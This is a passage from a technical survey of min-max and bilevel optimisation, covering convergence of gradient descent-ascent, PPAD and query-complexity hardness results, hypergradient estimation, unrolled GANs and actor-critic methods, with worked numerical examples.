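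The penalty outweighs any downward curvature in $x$, so the outer player no longer diverges while the inner player adapts. In the quadratic game, adding $(x-z)^2$ changes the curvature in $x$ from $-1$ to $1$. For fixed $z$, the players then converge at every ratio, including $\tau=0.5$, where plain descent-ascent diverges. They converge to a point where $x=0.4z$, so the centre $z$ moves towards 0 and the players do too.

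The method's slow variable is now the centre. In the version Ha analyses, the inner player's step is 1/48 of the outer player's, while the centre moves at a rate proportional to $1/\kappa$. This amounts to outer steps of order $1/(\kappa L)$ instead of $1/(\kappa^2L)$, which saves a factor of $\kappa$. Ha reports that Pan and Li proved in 2026 that, with exact gradients, no method that uses only gradients can beat $\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ under PL. Yang and colleagues note that a method with three nested loops achieves $\sqrt\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ if the inner problem is strongly concave.

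In extragradient methods, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then use those gradients to move from where they started. This requires two gradient evaluations per step. In the quadratic game at $\tau=1$ with a step size of 0.1, ordinary descent-ascent multiplies the error by 1.015 per step, while extragradient multiplies it by 0.985. With an outer step of 0.1, extragradient reduces the lowest stable ratio from about 1.43 to about 0.78.

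It is unclear how much this reduces the ratio in general. Li and colleagues prove that a ratio of $2\kappa$ is enough for extragradient near a solution, but leave the smallest workable ratio open. Extragradient also helps when the inner curvature is zero in some directions, as it is when the inner player has a whole line of best responses. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that descent-ascent can avoid such local minimax points, while extragradient with two time scales can find them.

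Negative step sizes are a stranger remedy. In the game $F=xy$ the inner problem has no curvature, so $\kappa$ is infinite and no ratio helps. With non-negative steps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, every simultaneous update multiplies areas in the $(x,y)$ plane by $1+\alpha\beta$, so the players cannot close in on 0 from every direction. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, let one player step backwards while the other steps forwards, and then swap the roles:

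$$(x,y)\;\to\;(x-hy,\;y-hx)\;\to\;\big((1-h^2)x,\;(1-h^2)y\big).$$

The forward and backward moves cancel except for a small pull towards 0. With $h=0.5$, each pair of updates cuts the distance to 0 by a quarter. For quadratic losses, each pair is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2$, which both players share the objective of reducing.

Shugart and Altschuler prove global convergence for convex-concave problems. Outside that class, shrinking $\|\nabla F\|$ can lead to a maximum of the outer function instead of a minimum. In the game $F=-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12xy-\tfrac12y^2$, the outer function has its maximum at 0. The same schedule with small $h$ would converge there, while plain descent-ascent moves away from it.

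### Whether real networks satisfy the PL condition

Yang and colleagues support the PL assumption by citing proofs that it holds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The argument is short for a squared loss. Let $e$ be the vector of errors on the training examples, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per example. The loss is $\tfrac12\|e\|^2$ and its gradient is $J^{\top}e$. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $JJ^{\top}$, then

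$$\tfrac12\|J^{\top}e\|^2\;\ge\;\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\|e\|^2 ,$$

which is the PL condition with $\mu=\lambda$. It requires independent rows, and therefore at least as many weights as examples. In a very wide network $J$ barely changes during training, so $\lambda$ stays positive.

That guarantee covers only the nearly linear regime, not networks whose features change substantially during training. The generator also keeps changing the discriminator's data, and the min-max theorems assume that one value of $\mu$ holds for every generator. That assumption is harder to satisfy as the generator improves. Suppose a real and a generated image have derivative rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, so the discriminator can barely tell them apart. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.005, $\kappa$ is about 400, and $\kappa^2$ is about 160,000. As the two images become more alike, $\lambda$ tends to zero.

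The original GAN loss also has a problem at the other extreme, when the discriminator can separate the real and generated examples perfectly and, as in the small GAN, has no best response. For a single example with score $t$ on the correct side, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$. At $t=10$, the PL inequality holds only if $\mu$ is below about 0.00002, which makes $\kappa$ at least 11,000 and $\kappa^2$ more than 100 million. Adding a gradient penalty does not by itself establish the PL inequality for a deep network.

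Yang and colleagues assume the condition holds, and so does Ha. If discriminators had condition numbers in the hundreds, GANs trained at ratios near 1 would fall far outside the global guarantee. Their success would then mean that either real games are much easier than the worst case or useful training does not require convergence.

The condition does not apply directly to a TD critic, whose update is not the gradient of a loss. With a target network, the wide-network argument can apply between refreshes of that network. But the theorems above also assume a single $F$ that one player lowers and the other raises, whereas the actor and critic have different objectives.

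## How hard min-max problems are when neither side is convex

The guarantees for a fixed time-scale ratio require an inner problem that is strongly concave or satisfies the PL condition, and a deep discriminator may meet neither requirement. Researchers proved in 2026 that when neither condition holds and the players' choices do not restrict each other, no method that works from values and gradients can guarantee finding even a very weak kind of solution in a reasonable number of steps.

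### A weak kind of solution

Let each player control $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A pair $(x,y)$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point if

$$-\nabla_xF(x,y)\cdot(x'-x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla_yF(x,y)\cdot(y'-y)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for all allowed }x',y'.$$

The left-hand sides estimate, to first order, how much a player would gain by moving to $x'$ or $y'$. Both gradients must be small well inside the box, but a gradient may be large at the edge if it pushes the player outwards.

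Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, point out that standard local solutions, including local Nash and local minimax points, are all stationary, but so are much worse points. In the game $F=(x-y)^2$, where each player chooses one number, every point with $x=y$ is stationary, even though $F$ is 0 there, its lowest possible value and the worst outcome for the inner player.

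This game has no Nash equilibrium, because the outer player always wants to match the inner player, who always wants to move away. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) use it as an example in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* and prove that deciding whether a game has even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard. Stationary points, by contrast, always exist. A step of descent-ascent, clipped to stay in the box, is a continuous map from the box to itself, and its fixed points are the stationary points. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map has a fixed point but gives no efficient way to find one.

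### The cost of finding one

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of these problems by the number of queries an algorithm needs, where one query returns the value and gradient of $F$ at one point. Bernasconi and colleagues compare three cases for smooth losses.

| Loss | What the algorithm finds | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | an approximate global solution | polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
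| Non-convex in $x$, concave in $y$ | an approximate local solution | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Non-convex in $x$, non-concave in $y$ | an approximate stationary point | exponential in $d$, even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks only like a power of $1/d$ |

Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ but multiplies $1/\varepsilon$ by 100.

Non-convexity alone does not make the number of queries exponential. For a single non-convex loss, gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, because every step lowers the loss until the gradient is small. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that this argument fails with two opposed players because the outer player's moves lower $F$ and the inner player's moves raise it. Along a path of improving moves, $F$ can alternate between 0 and −1 for arbitrarily many steps, so its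 value does not show how far the path has come, and the path may even return to its start.

### PPAD and CLS

A short program can define a graph with $2^{100}$ nodes, about $10^{30}$, by computing the next and previous node for any given node. If each node has at most one arrow in and one out, the graph consists of separate lines and cycles. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or another start. An end must exist because a line in a finite graph has to stop. But following the arrows at a billion steps per second could take 40 trillion years, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such graph.

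The class PPAD contains all problems that translate efficiently into this search. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, and so is finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games.

The class CLS describes an easier search in which every node on a line also has a score that rises along the arrows. The score rules out cycles and measures progress, but the lines can still be extremely long. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, prove that finding a point where gradient descent stops is CLS-complete. That problem is hard only when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small, whereas min-max problems are already hard at accuracies where gradient descent on a single loss is fast.

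### From joint to independent constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first such hardness proof, but they needed constraints that tie the two players together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe the form of loss behind the proofs of this kind. Take a map $T$ from the box to itself whose fixed points are hard to find, and let

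$$F(x,y)=\big(x-T(x)\big)\cdot(x-y).$$

The inner gradient is $-(x-T(x))$. The outer gradient is $x-T(x)$ plus a term proportional to $x-y$, which is negligible if the constraints keep $x$ close to $y$. In that case, each player could gain by moving towards $T(x)$ unless $x$ is already close to $T(x)$, so a stationary point gives an approximate fixed point of $T$.

This loss is linear in $y$, and such problems take only polynomially many queries when the constraints are independent, so the hardness comes from the joint constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that even a bilinear loss is hard if the two players have different constraints. A GAN has no joint constraints, because the set of allowed discriminators does not depend on the generator's weights.

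In February 2026 Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that these min-max problems are PPAD-hard when each player's constraints do not depend on the other's choice. A reward for staying close cannot simply replace a constraint that keeps the players close, because in a zero-sum game a reward for one player is a penalty for the other, who then tries to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encoded information in the distance between the players.

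1. They start from a circuit with feedback loops. A solution assigns each wire 0, 1 or "undetermined" so that every gate is satisfied. Finding one is PPAD-hard.
2. Each wire gets its own outer and inner variables. If they are far apart, the wire reads 1, and if they are close together, it reads 0.
3. When the gate feeding a wire outputs 1, a term in $F$ drives the two players apart on that wire. The players can stay together only at a solution of a second PPAD-hard problem hidden in that term.
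4. At any stationary point, either all the wires agree with their gates, which solves the circuit, or the players are close on a wire that should read 1, which solves the hidden problem.

A wire's variables also affect the gates that the wire feeds, and this disturbs the variables' gradients. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore give each wire many copies of its variables and add a different multiple of $(x_i-y_i)^2$ for each copy $i$. The added term nearly cancels the disturbance in some of the copies.

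### A bound without unproved assumptions

PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves. Most researchers believe it does, but nobody has proved it. The query bound that Bernasconi and colleagues proved in May 2026 does not depend on this assumption. It applies to algorithms that get information about $F$ only through queries, as gradient-based training does.

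Their proof adds to the circuit a gate that queries a black box, and replaces the hidden problem with a search for a fixed point of a map built from the same black box. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that finding approximate fixed points of an unknown map can take exponentially many queries, and the new proof builds on their bound. Answering one query about $F$ takes only polynomially many queries to the black box, so an efficient min-max algorithm would find fixed points with fewer queries than the 1989 bound allows. The new result holds however much computation the algorithm does between queries. It also holds if each query returns derivatives up to any fixed order, so it covers Newton-type methods, which use second derivatives.

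The distinction matters because hardness results can lose their support. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and many other hardness results that researchers had derived from it lost their support. The refutation does not settle whether PPAD problems have fast algorithms. If they do, the PPAD-hardness of min-max problems would no longer be an obstacle, but the query bound would still hold.

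### Quadratic losses and two variables

The losses in these proofs are complicated, so they left open whether the problem is easier for simple losses. In June 2026 two groups independently proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses: Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*. The problem remains hard even when the loss is linear in each variable separately and each variable appears in at most three terms. Such a loss can still be non-convex because it can contain products of one player's own variables. For example, $x_1x_2$ curves upwards along the line $x_1=x_2$ and downwards along $x_1=-x_2$.

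The exponential query bound cannot apply to quadratics, because $2d+1$ gradient queries determine a quadratic loss in $2d$ variables up to a constant. The difficulty is in computing a solution once the loss is known. This would only require solving a system of linear equations if the variables were unbounded, but with bounds one must also determine which variables are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between. For 50 variables per player, there are $3^{100}$ such patterns, or about $5\times10^{47}$.

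Anagnostides and colleagues also apply the result to teams whose members share a goal but choose independently. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side, although linear programming does it efficiently with one.

*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) studies the smallest case, in which each player controls one number. It proves that this case is CLS-hard and that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ queries to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 queries at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and a million at $10^{-12}$. The two-variable problem therefore poses little difficulty at moderate accuracy, but each further digit of accuracy multiplies the bound by about three. For convex-concave losses, the number of queries grows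 only polynomially with the number of digits.

### Cycles that trap standard algorithms

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show how common methods fail on a game with one number per player,

$$F(x,y)=xy+c\,\big(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4\big),$$

where $c$ is small and positive. In continuous time with equal speeds, the players follow $\dot x=-y$ and $\dot y=x+c(y-y^3)$. Their squared distance from 0, $r^2$, changes at the rate $2c(y^2-y^4)$, which averages about $c\,(r^2-\tfrac34r^4)$ over a circuit. This is positive when $r^2$ is below $4/3$ and negative when it is above. Small circles therefore grow and large ones shrink, and the players end up circling at a distance of about 1.15. The only stationary point, $(0,0)$, repels them.

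For $c=0$, extragradient converges to 0 because its trial step adds a slight inward pull. That pull shrinks with the step size, but the outward push from $c$ does not. Hsieh and colleagues prove that if extragradient and several related methods start close to the cycle and use small enough, decreasing step sizes, they stay near it with high probability. The result also covers alternating updates and several inner steps per outer step. In simulations, Adam and several second-order methods also failed.

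A faster inner player does not stop the cycling. At time-scale ratio $\tau$, the matrix of the linearised dynamics at $(0,0)$ has trace $\tau c$, which is positive, so the point is unstable at every ratio, whereas in Mourrat's example a large enough ratio restores convergence. A higher ratio does keep $x$ closer to 0 here, where the outer function has its minimum. With $c=0.01$, $x$ swings about 1.15 to either side of 0 at equal speeds, but only about 0.12 at a ratio of 100. In the limit of an infinitely fast inner player, $y$ jumps between two local maxima, near 1 and −1, and $x$ stays within $0.385c$ of 0. Training can therefore give a nearly optimal outer model without converging.

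Hsieh and colleagues' second example has a stable solution near $(0.08,0.4)$, surrounded by an unstable cycle. Runs that start outside this cycle move away from the solution and towards a second cycle further out. Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale GAN training.

### Whether real networks are this hard

Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is the fundamental reason GANs are difficult to train. Their theorem does not establish this, because it concerns specially built losses, and nobody has shown that GAN losses contain anything like the circuits in them. Worst-case hardness has also been a poor predictor of how difficult it is to train a single network. Fearnley and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a local minimum of a general non-convex loss unless P = NP, yet gradient descent trains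 large networks well.

The constants in the query bound also limit its practical relevance. With the values that Bernasconi and colleagues choose in their proof, even the smallest hard instance has more than $10^{64}$ variables per player. A more efficient construction might reduce this number, but the present one does not apply to networks that anyone could build. The bound also requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as $d$ grows, so it does not rule out an algorithm that uses about $d^{1/\varepsilon}$ queries for a fixed $\varepsilon$. With a million variables and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that would still be $10^{60}$ queries.

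The bounded domain also matters, as the quadratic case shows, but removing the bounds does not make the general problem easy. Fearnley and colleagues point out that without bounds, just deciding whether a stationary point exists is NP-hard, even for minimisation.

Algorithms with guarantees need the problem to have additional structure. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) review the usual assumptions in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*.

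| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| PL, or the more general Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) condition | every inner stationary point is a global optimum |
| Local KL | the same near the inner optimum, where training must also start |
| Minty condition | from every point, the descent-ascent direction never leads away from one particular solution |
| Weak Minty condition | the same, with a limited amount of movement away allowed |

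The method that Dong and colleagues proposed in September 2026 needs none of these. It measures how far the inner player is from a stationary point by the gap

$$g(x,y)=\max_v\Big\{F(x,v)-\tfrac p2\|v-y\|^2\Big\}-F(x,y).$$

If $p$ is larger than the smoothness constant of $F$, the maximisation over $v$ is strongly concave and therefore easy. The gap $g$ is never negative and is zero exactly when $\nabla_yF=0$. The method minimises $F+\rho g$ over $x$ and $y$ together, with a large constant $\rho$. Both variables now descend the same function, so they cannot cycle. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to find a point where both gradients have norm at most $\varepsilon$.

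The proof assumes that points with a low value of $F+\rho g$ lie in a bounded region and that, near inner stationary points, the inner gradient changes at least in proportion to the distance moved. The second condition holds if the inner curvature is non-zero in every direction at each such point. It fails where an inner maximum disappears as $x$ changes, because the curvature passes through zero there. This happens at $x=\pm0.385c$ in Hsieh and colleagues' first game, so the theorem does not cover that game.

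The method does not guarantee that the inner player ends up at a maximum. Dong and colleagues give an example with a stationary point where $F=0$, although the inner player could reach 12.5. They also tested the method on

$$F=-\tfrac12x^2+x(y_1+2y_2)+\tfrac12y_1^2-\tfrac12y_2^2 .$$

The method brought the gradients down to $10^{-6}$ after 14,586 gradient evaluations, while descent-ascent diverged for all three pairs of step sizes tested. It found the stationary point $(0,0)$, as guaranteed, but the nested problem has no solution. The inner player can raise $F$ without limit by increasing $y_1$, so the outer function is infinite everywhere.

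## Inner and outer models with different losses

The two models have exactly opposite losses in a min-max problem, but not in many other nested problems, such as choosing a weight penalty. In those problems, the outer gradient includes a term for how the inner optimum changes with the outer variables, and that term involves second derivatives.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Suppose the inner loss is smooth and has non-zero curvature in every direction at its minimum $y^*(x)$. The inner gradient is zero there, and it stays zero as $x$ changes:

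$$f_y\big(x,y^*(x)\big)=0 .$$

Subscripts stand for derivatives. Differentiating this equation with respect to $x$ gives $f_{yx}+f_{yy}\,\frac{dy^*}{dx}=0$, so the best response moves at the rate $-f_{yy}^{-1}f_{yx}$. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient,

$$\nabla\Phi(x)=F_x-f_{xy}\,f_{yy}^{-1}F_y ,$$

with every derivative taken at $(x,y^*(x))$. The direct term, $F_x$, treats the inner model as fixed. The rest is the indirect term.

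Tuning a weight penalty shows how much the indirect term can matter. Let the inner model be a single weight $y$ with training target 2 and penalty strength $x$, and let the target on data kept out of training be 1:

$$f=\tfrac12(y-2)^2+\tfrac x2y^2,\qquad F=\tfrac12(y-1)^2 .$$

The best response is $y^*(x)=2/(1+x)$, so the ideal penalty is $x=1$. The direct term is zero everywhere because $F$ does not contain $x$, so a learner that used only this term would never change the penalty. At $x=0$ the weight is 2, and the derivatives are $f_{xy}=2$, $f_{yy}=1$ and $F_y=1$. The hypergradient is therefore $-2$, and gradient descent raises the penalty toward 1.

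$F_x$ and $F_y$ are ordinary gradients, but $f_{yy}$, the Hessian of the inner loss, is a matrix. For a network with a million weights it has $10^{12}$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. Zucchet and Sacramento explain how to avoid forming this matrix by solving $f_{yy}v=F_y$ for a single vector $v$, using gradient descent or the faster conjugate gradient method. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Multiplying $v$ by $f_{xy}$ then completes the indirect term. For a strongly convex inner problem, the error in the hypergradient grows at most in proportion to the errors in $y$ and $v$.

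### When the indirect term drops out

In a min-max problem $f=-F$, so $F_y=-f_y$, which is zero at the best response. The indirect term then disappears and the outer player can follow $F_x$ alone, but only at the best response. This argument does not apply to the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, because the discriminator does not minimise the negative of that loss. Practitioners still omit the term with this loss.

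In actor-critic learning the indirect term is usually not zero, but the policy gradient theorem expresses it in another form. Suppose an agent makes two successive choices, going left with probability $p$ each time. The first choice has no effect, and the second gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is $0.9p$. At the first choice both options have value $0.9p$, so shifting probability between them gains nothing and the direct term is zero. The whole gradient, 0.9, comes from the change in those values as $p$ rises.

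The theorem gives the same number by adding the direct terms over all the states the agent visits. Here the second choice contributes 1, discounted to 0.9. More generally, an action's value changes because behaviour at later states changes, and the direct terms at those states already count this. If the critic is exact, the actor can therefore ignore how the critic's optimum moves. Hong and colleagues assume that the critic's features can represent every policy's value function, but compatible features are enough for the gradient at the current policy, as shown earlier. A neural critic generally satisfies neither condition.

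### A single loop with two step sizes

With noisy data, estimating the inverse Hessian takes some care, because the inverse of an average is not the average of the inverses. If the curvature in a random batch is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the correct inverse is ½, but inverting each sample and averaging gives ⅔. Hong and colleagues use the series

$$f_{yy}^{-1}=c\,\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-c\,f_{yy})^i,$$

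which converges for small enough $c>0$. They cut the series off after some number of terms, pick one of the remaining terms at random, and compute it from independent batches. For an average curvature of 2 and $c=0.25$, ten terms give the inverse to within 0.1%. The number of terms has to grow only like the logarithm of the number of updates.

The single-loop method from the first section uses this estimate and takes one inner and one outer step per round. The inner problem must be strongly convex. The table gives the rates for three kinds of outer function, leaving out constants.

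| Outer function | Outer and inner step sizes | Quantity that shrinks | Rate | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $k^{-1}$, $k^{-2/3}$ | squared distance to the optimum | $k^{-2/3}$ | 0.0001 |
| Convex | $K^{-3/4}$, $K^{-1/2}$ | gap to the optimal value | $K^{-1/4}$ | 0.03 |
| Non-convex | $K^{-3/5}$, $K^{-2/5}$ | squared gradient | $K^{-2/5}$ | 0.004 |

$K$ is the total number of rounds, fixed in advance. To bring the squared gradient of a non-convex outer function down to 0.01, the single-loop method needs about 100,000 samples for each model, while an earlier double-loop method by Ghadimi and Wang needs about 10,000 for the outer model and a million for the inner one. The proof uses only the size of the inner error, not the cancellation that later work exploited, so the single-loop method may well be faster than these rates.

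Hong and colleagues tested the method on 50,000 images of clothing, each with its label corrupted with probability 0.4. The outer variables are one weight per image, and the inner model is a linear classifier trained on the weighted images. The outer loss is the classifier's error on clean images, so minimising it tends to reduce the weight of images with corrupted labels. Averaged over three runs, the single-loop method outperformed a double-loop method, a large-batch method and a method that uses the full dataset at each step. The linear classifier satisfies the strong convexity assumption, but a deep network would not.

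In the actor-critic version, the critic learns by TD and the actor multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. The gap between the policy's return and the global optimum shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ in the number of updates $K$, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many updates. Because the return is not a concave function of the policy, the proof relies instead on an identity: the shortfall of any policy equals the average advantage, under that policy's own values, of acting as the optimal policy would. The theorem assumes exact features, independent samples from each policy's long-run distribution, and an optimal policy that visits often enough all the states that other policies reach.

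### Differentiating through a few inner steps

Unrolling avoids the inverse Hessian by replacing the best response with the result of $K$ inner gradient steps, which is an explicit function of $x$ that ordinary backpropagation can differentiate. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) applied this to GANs. Before each generator update, the method simulates $K$ discriminator steps and differentiates the generator's loss through all of them. The real discriminator then takes a single ordinary step.

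The quadratic game $F=-\tfrac12x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$ shows the effect of unrolling. The true outer gradient is $3x$. If $y$ starts at 0 and the inner step size is 0.1, the outer player's gradient is $(3-4\cdot0.9^K)\,x$ after $K$ ordinary inner steps and $(3-4\cdot0.81^K)\,x$ with $K$ unrolled steps.

| $K$ | Ordinary inner steps | Unrolled inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-1.00\,x$ | $-1.00\,x$ |
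| 1 | $-0.60\,x$ | $-0.24\,x$ |
| 5 | $0.64\,x$ | $1.61\,x$ |
| 10 | $1.61\,x$ | $2.51\,x$ |

In this game five unrolled steps give the same gradient as ten ordinary ones. The unrolled gradient differs from the ordinary one by the indirect term, which is zero when the discriminator reaches its optimum but not before. Metz and colleagues call this the missing gradient term. In ordinary training, each generator step moves towards the single image that the current discriminator rates highest. The missing term accounts for the lower score that the discriminator would then give that image, which makes the generator less likely to collapse onto it.

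Unrolling also damps the circling in the one-number GAN of Mescheder and colleagues. Near the equilibrium, its loss is $xy/2$ plus a constant. Unrolling $K$ steps with inner step size $\eta$ adds $K\eta x^2/4$, which pulls the generator towards 0, a pull it otherwise lacks. With $K=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and both players learning at the same speed, the eigenvalues change from $\pm0.5i$ to $-0.25\pm0.43i$.

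On eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, an ordinary GAN jumped from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time, while a GAN with ten unrolled steps soon covered them all. Results were worse when the generator used the simulated discriminator but did not differentiate through its updates, so the gain does not come only from a better-trained discriminator. Metz and colleagues also counted how many of the 1,000 combinations of three handwritten digits a GAN produced.

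| Discriminator size (relative to generator) | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Metz and colleagues chose small networks for this test because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. A single unrolling step did not always help, and on coloured digits it made the range of colours less accurate at all three network sizes. On CIFAR-10, images from all versions looked equally good. But when they searched each generator for the closest match to given training images, the version with ten steps came closest for 61% of them and the ordinary GAN for less than 1%. The computation needed for each generator update grows linearly with the number of unrolling steps, $K$.

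### Penalising the inner gap

The third approach needs only first derivatives. Lee and colleagues let $y$ deviate from the best response at a price, by minimising

$$F(x,y)+\lambda\big(f(x,y)-\min_z f(x,z)\big)$$

over $x$ and $y$. A third variable, $z$, tracks the true inner minimum. The outer model descends the gradient

$$F_x(x,y)+\lambda\big(f_x(x,y)-f_x(x,z)\big).$$

For large $\lambda$, the outer loss pulls $y$ away from $z$ by only about $-f_{yy}^{-1}F_y/\lambda$. Multiplying the resulting difference in $f_x$ by $\lambda$ therefore approximates the indirect term, $-f_{xy}f_{yy}^{-1}F_y$, without computing any second derivative. Zucchet and Sacramento call this estimator equilibrium propagation, with $1/\lambda$ as the strength of the pull.

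In the weight-penalty example at $x=0$, where the hypergradient is $-2$, the estimate is $-1.78$ with $\lambda=10$ and $-1.98$ with $\lambda=100$. The bias shrinks like $1/\lambda$, but the effect of errors in the inner variables grows in proportion to $\lambda$. If $z$ is 1.99 instead of 2, the estimate changes from $-1.78$ to $-1.58$ at $\lambda=10$, but from $-1.98$ to $0.02$ at $\lambda=100$, which makes it useless.

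Lee and colleagues prove convergence in continuous time when all three variables move at once. The inner problem must be strongly convex, and both $y$ and $z$ must move faster than explicit thresholds that scale with the inverse square of the inner curvature. To bring the average squared hypergradient below $\varepsilon$, they take $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and a training time of order $1/\varepsilon$. In discrete time, a large $\lambda$ also forces smaller steps because it steepens the loss for $y$.

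### Actors that anticipate the critic

Zheng and colleagues tested whether including the indirect term helps in actor-critic learning. In their one-step example from the first section, where the critic is $w\theta$ and the true reward is $-\theta^2/5$, an ordinary actor moves in the direction $w$. The full derivative, which includes the critic's response, is $-w-0.6\,\theta$. At $\theta=0.5$, the two compare as follows.

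| Critic's weight | Ordinary direction | With the critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| $w=-0.1$ (best response) | −0.1 | −0.2 (exact) |
| $w=-0.5$ | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The best action is 0, so at $w=0.5$ the ordinary actor moves the wrong way. In simulations it circled repeatedly before settling, while the actor with the full derivative went almost straight to the solution. But at $w=-0.5$ the full derivative has the wrong sign, because its formula assumes that the critic is already at its best response.

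For neural critics the Hessian can be nearly singular, so Zheng and colleagues add a constant to its diagonal before inverting it. A very large constant gives back the ordinary actor update. They applied the method to three algorithms on simulated control tasks:

- In basic actor-critic learning, the full derivative combined with several critic steps per actor step did best on every task. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it did better with one critic step than the ordinary method with 80.
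- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from stored data and chooses one definite action in each state. An actor that anticipated the critic beat the ordinary version clearly on every task. A critic that anticipated the actor did so on all tasks but one.
- Soft actor-critic rewards the policy for staying random. Here the gain was much smaller.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the reward for randomness already makes the game better conditioned, and it removed most of the circling in their one-step example. Their theorem guarantees convergence only if training starts near a stable equilibrium, the time-scale ratio grows without limit, and the inverse Hessian is exact, so it does not cover the regularised version used in the experiments.

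### An inner problem with two minima

All these methods have guarantees for inner problems with a single, well-behaved solution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, show what can happen otherwise with the problem

$$F=(x-2)^2+y^2,\qquad f=\tfrac14y^4-\tfrac12xy^2 .$$

The inner gradient is $y(y^2-x)$. For $x\le0$ the only minimum is at $y=0$, and the outer function is $(x-2)^2$, which is at least 4. For $x>0$ there are two equally good minima, $y=\pm\sqrt x$, with a local maximum at $y=0$ between them. Both minima give

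$$\Phi(x)=(x-2)^2+x ,$$

so the solution is $x=1.5$, with a value of 1.75.

The point $(2,0)$ has a lower outer loss of 0, and the inner gradient is also zero there, but the inner loss is at a maximum. Minimising the inner loss at $x=2$ would move the inner model to $\pm\sqrt2$ and raise the outer loss to 2. Zhang and colleagues ran four existing methods from two starting points, and all of them ended at inner stationary points that were not minima.

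These methods accept such points because they replace "minimum" with a condition that any stationary point satisfies. For example, if a method penalises the squared inner gradient, the total loss at $(2,0)$ is zero for every penalty weight, so the point is a global minimum of that loss. A penalty on the inner gap could detect the problem, since the gap at $(2,0)$ is 1, but only if the tracker $z$ reaches a true minimum. If $z$ also sits at 0, the measured gap is zero. The hypergradient formula does not help either, because it uses only the fact that the inner gradient is zero, and at $(2,0)$ it gives exactly 0.

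A different problem arises at $x=0$, where the best response splits into two branches with slopes $\pm1/(2\sqrt x)$. The size of the slope is 5 at $x=0.01$ and 50 at $x=0.0001$, but the two-time-scale theorem needs a bounded slope so that the target moves slowly whenever the outer model does. The inner curvature at the minima is $2x$, so the inner model also learns more and more slowly as $x$ approaches zero and its target speeds up.

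### Three repairs

The PL condition rules out such problems by assumption, because it makes every inner stationary point a global minimum, which is false here for every $x>0$. *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual conditions for a constrained optimum can fail even under PL. One example is $F=y$ and $f=\tfrac12y^2$, with no outer variable. The solution is $y=0$, where the inner gradient is 0 and the outer gradient is 1. No multiple of the inner gradient can cancel the outer one, so the standard equation has no solution.

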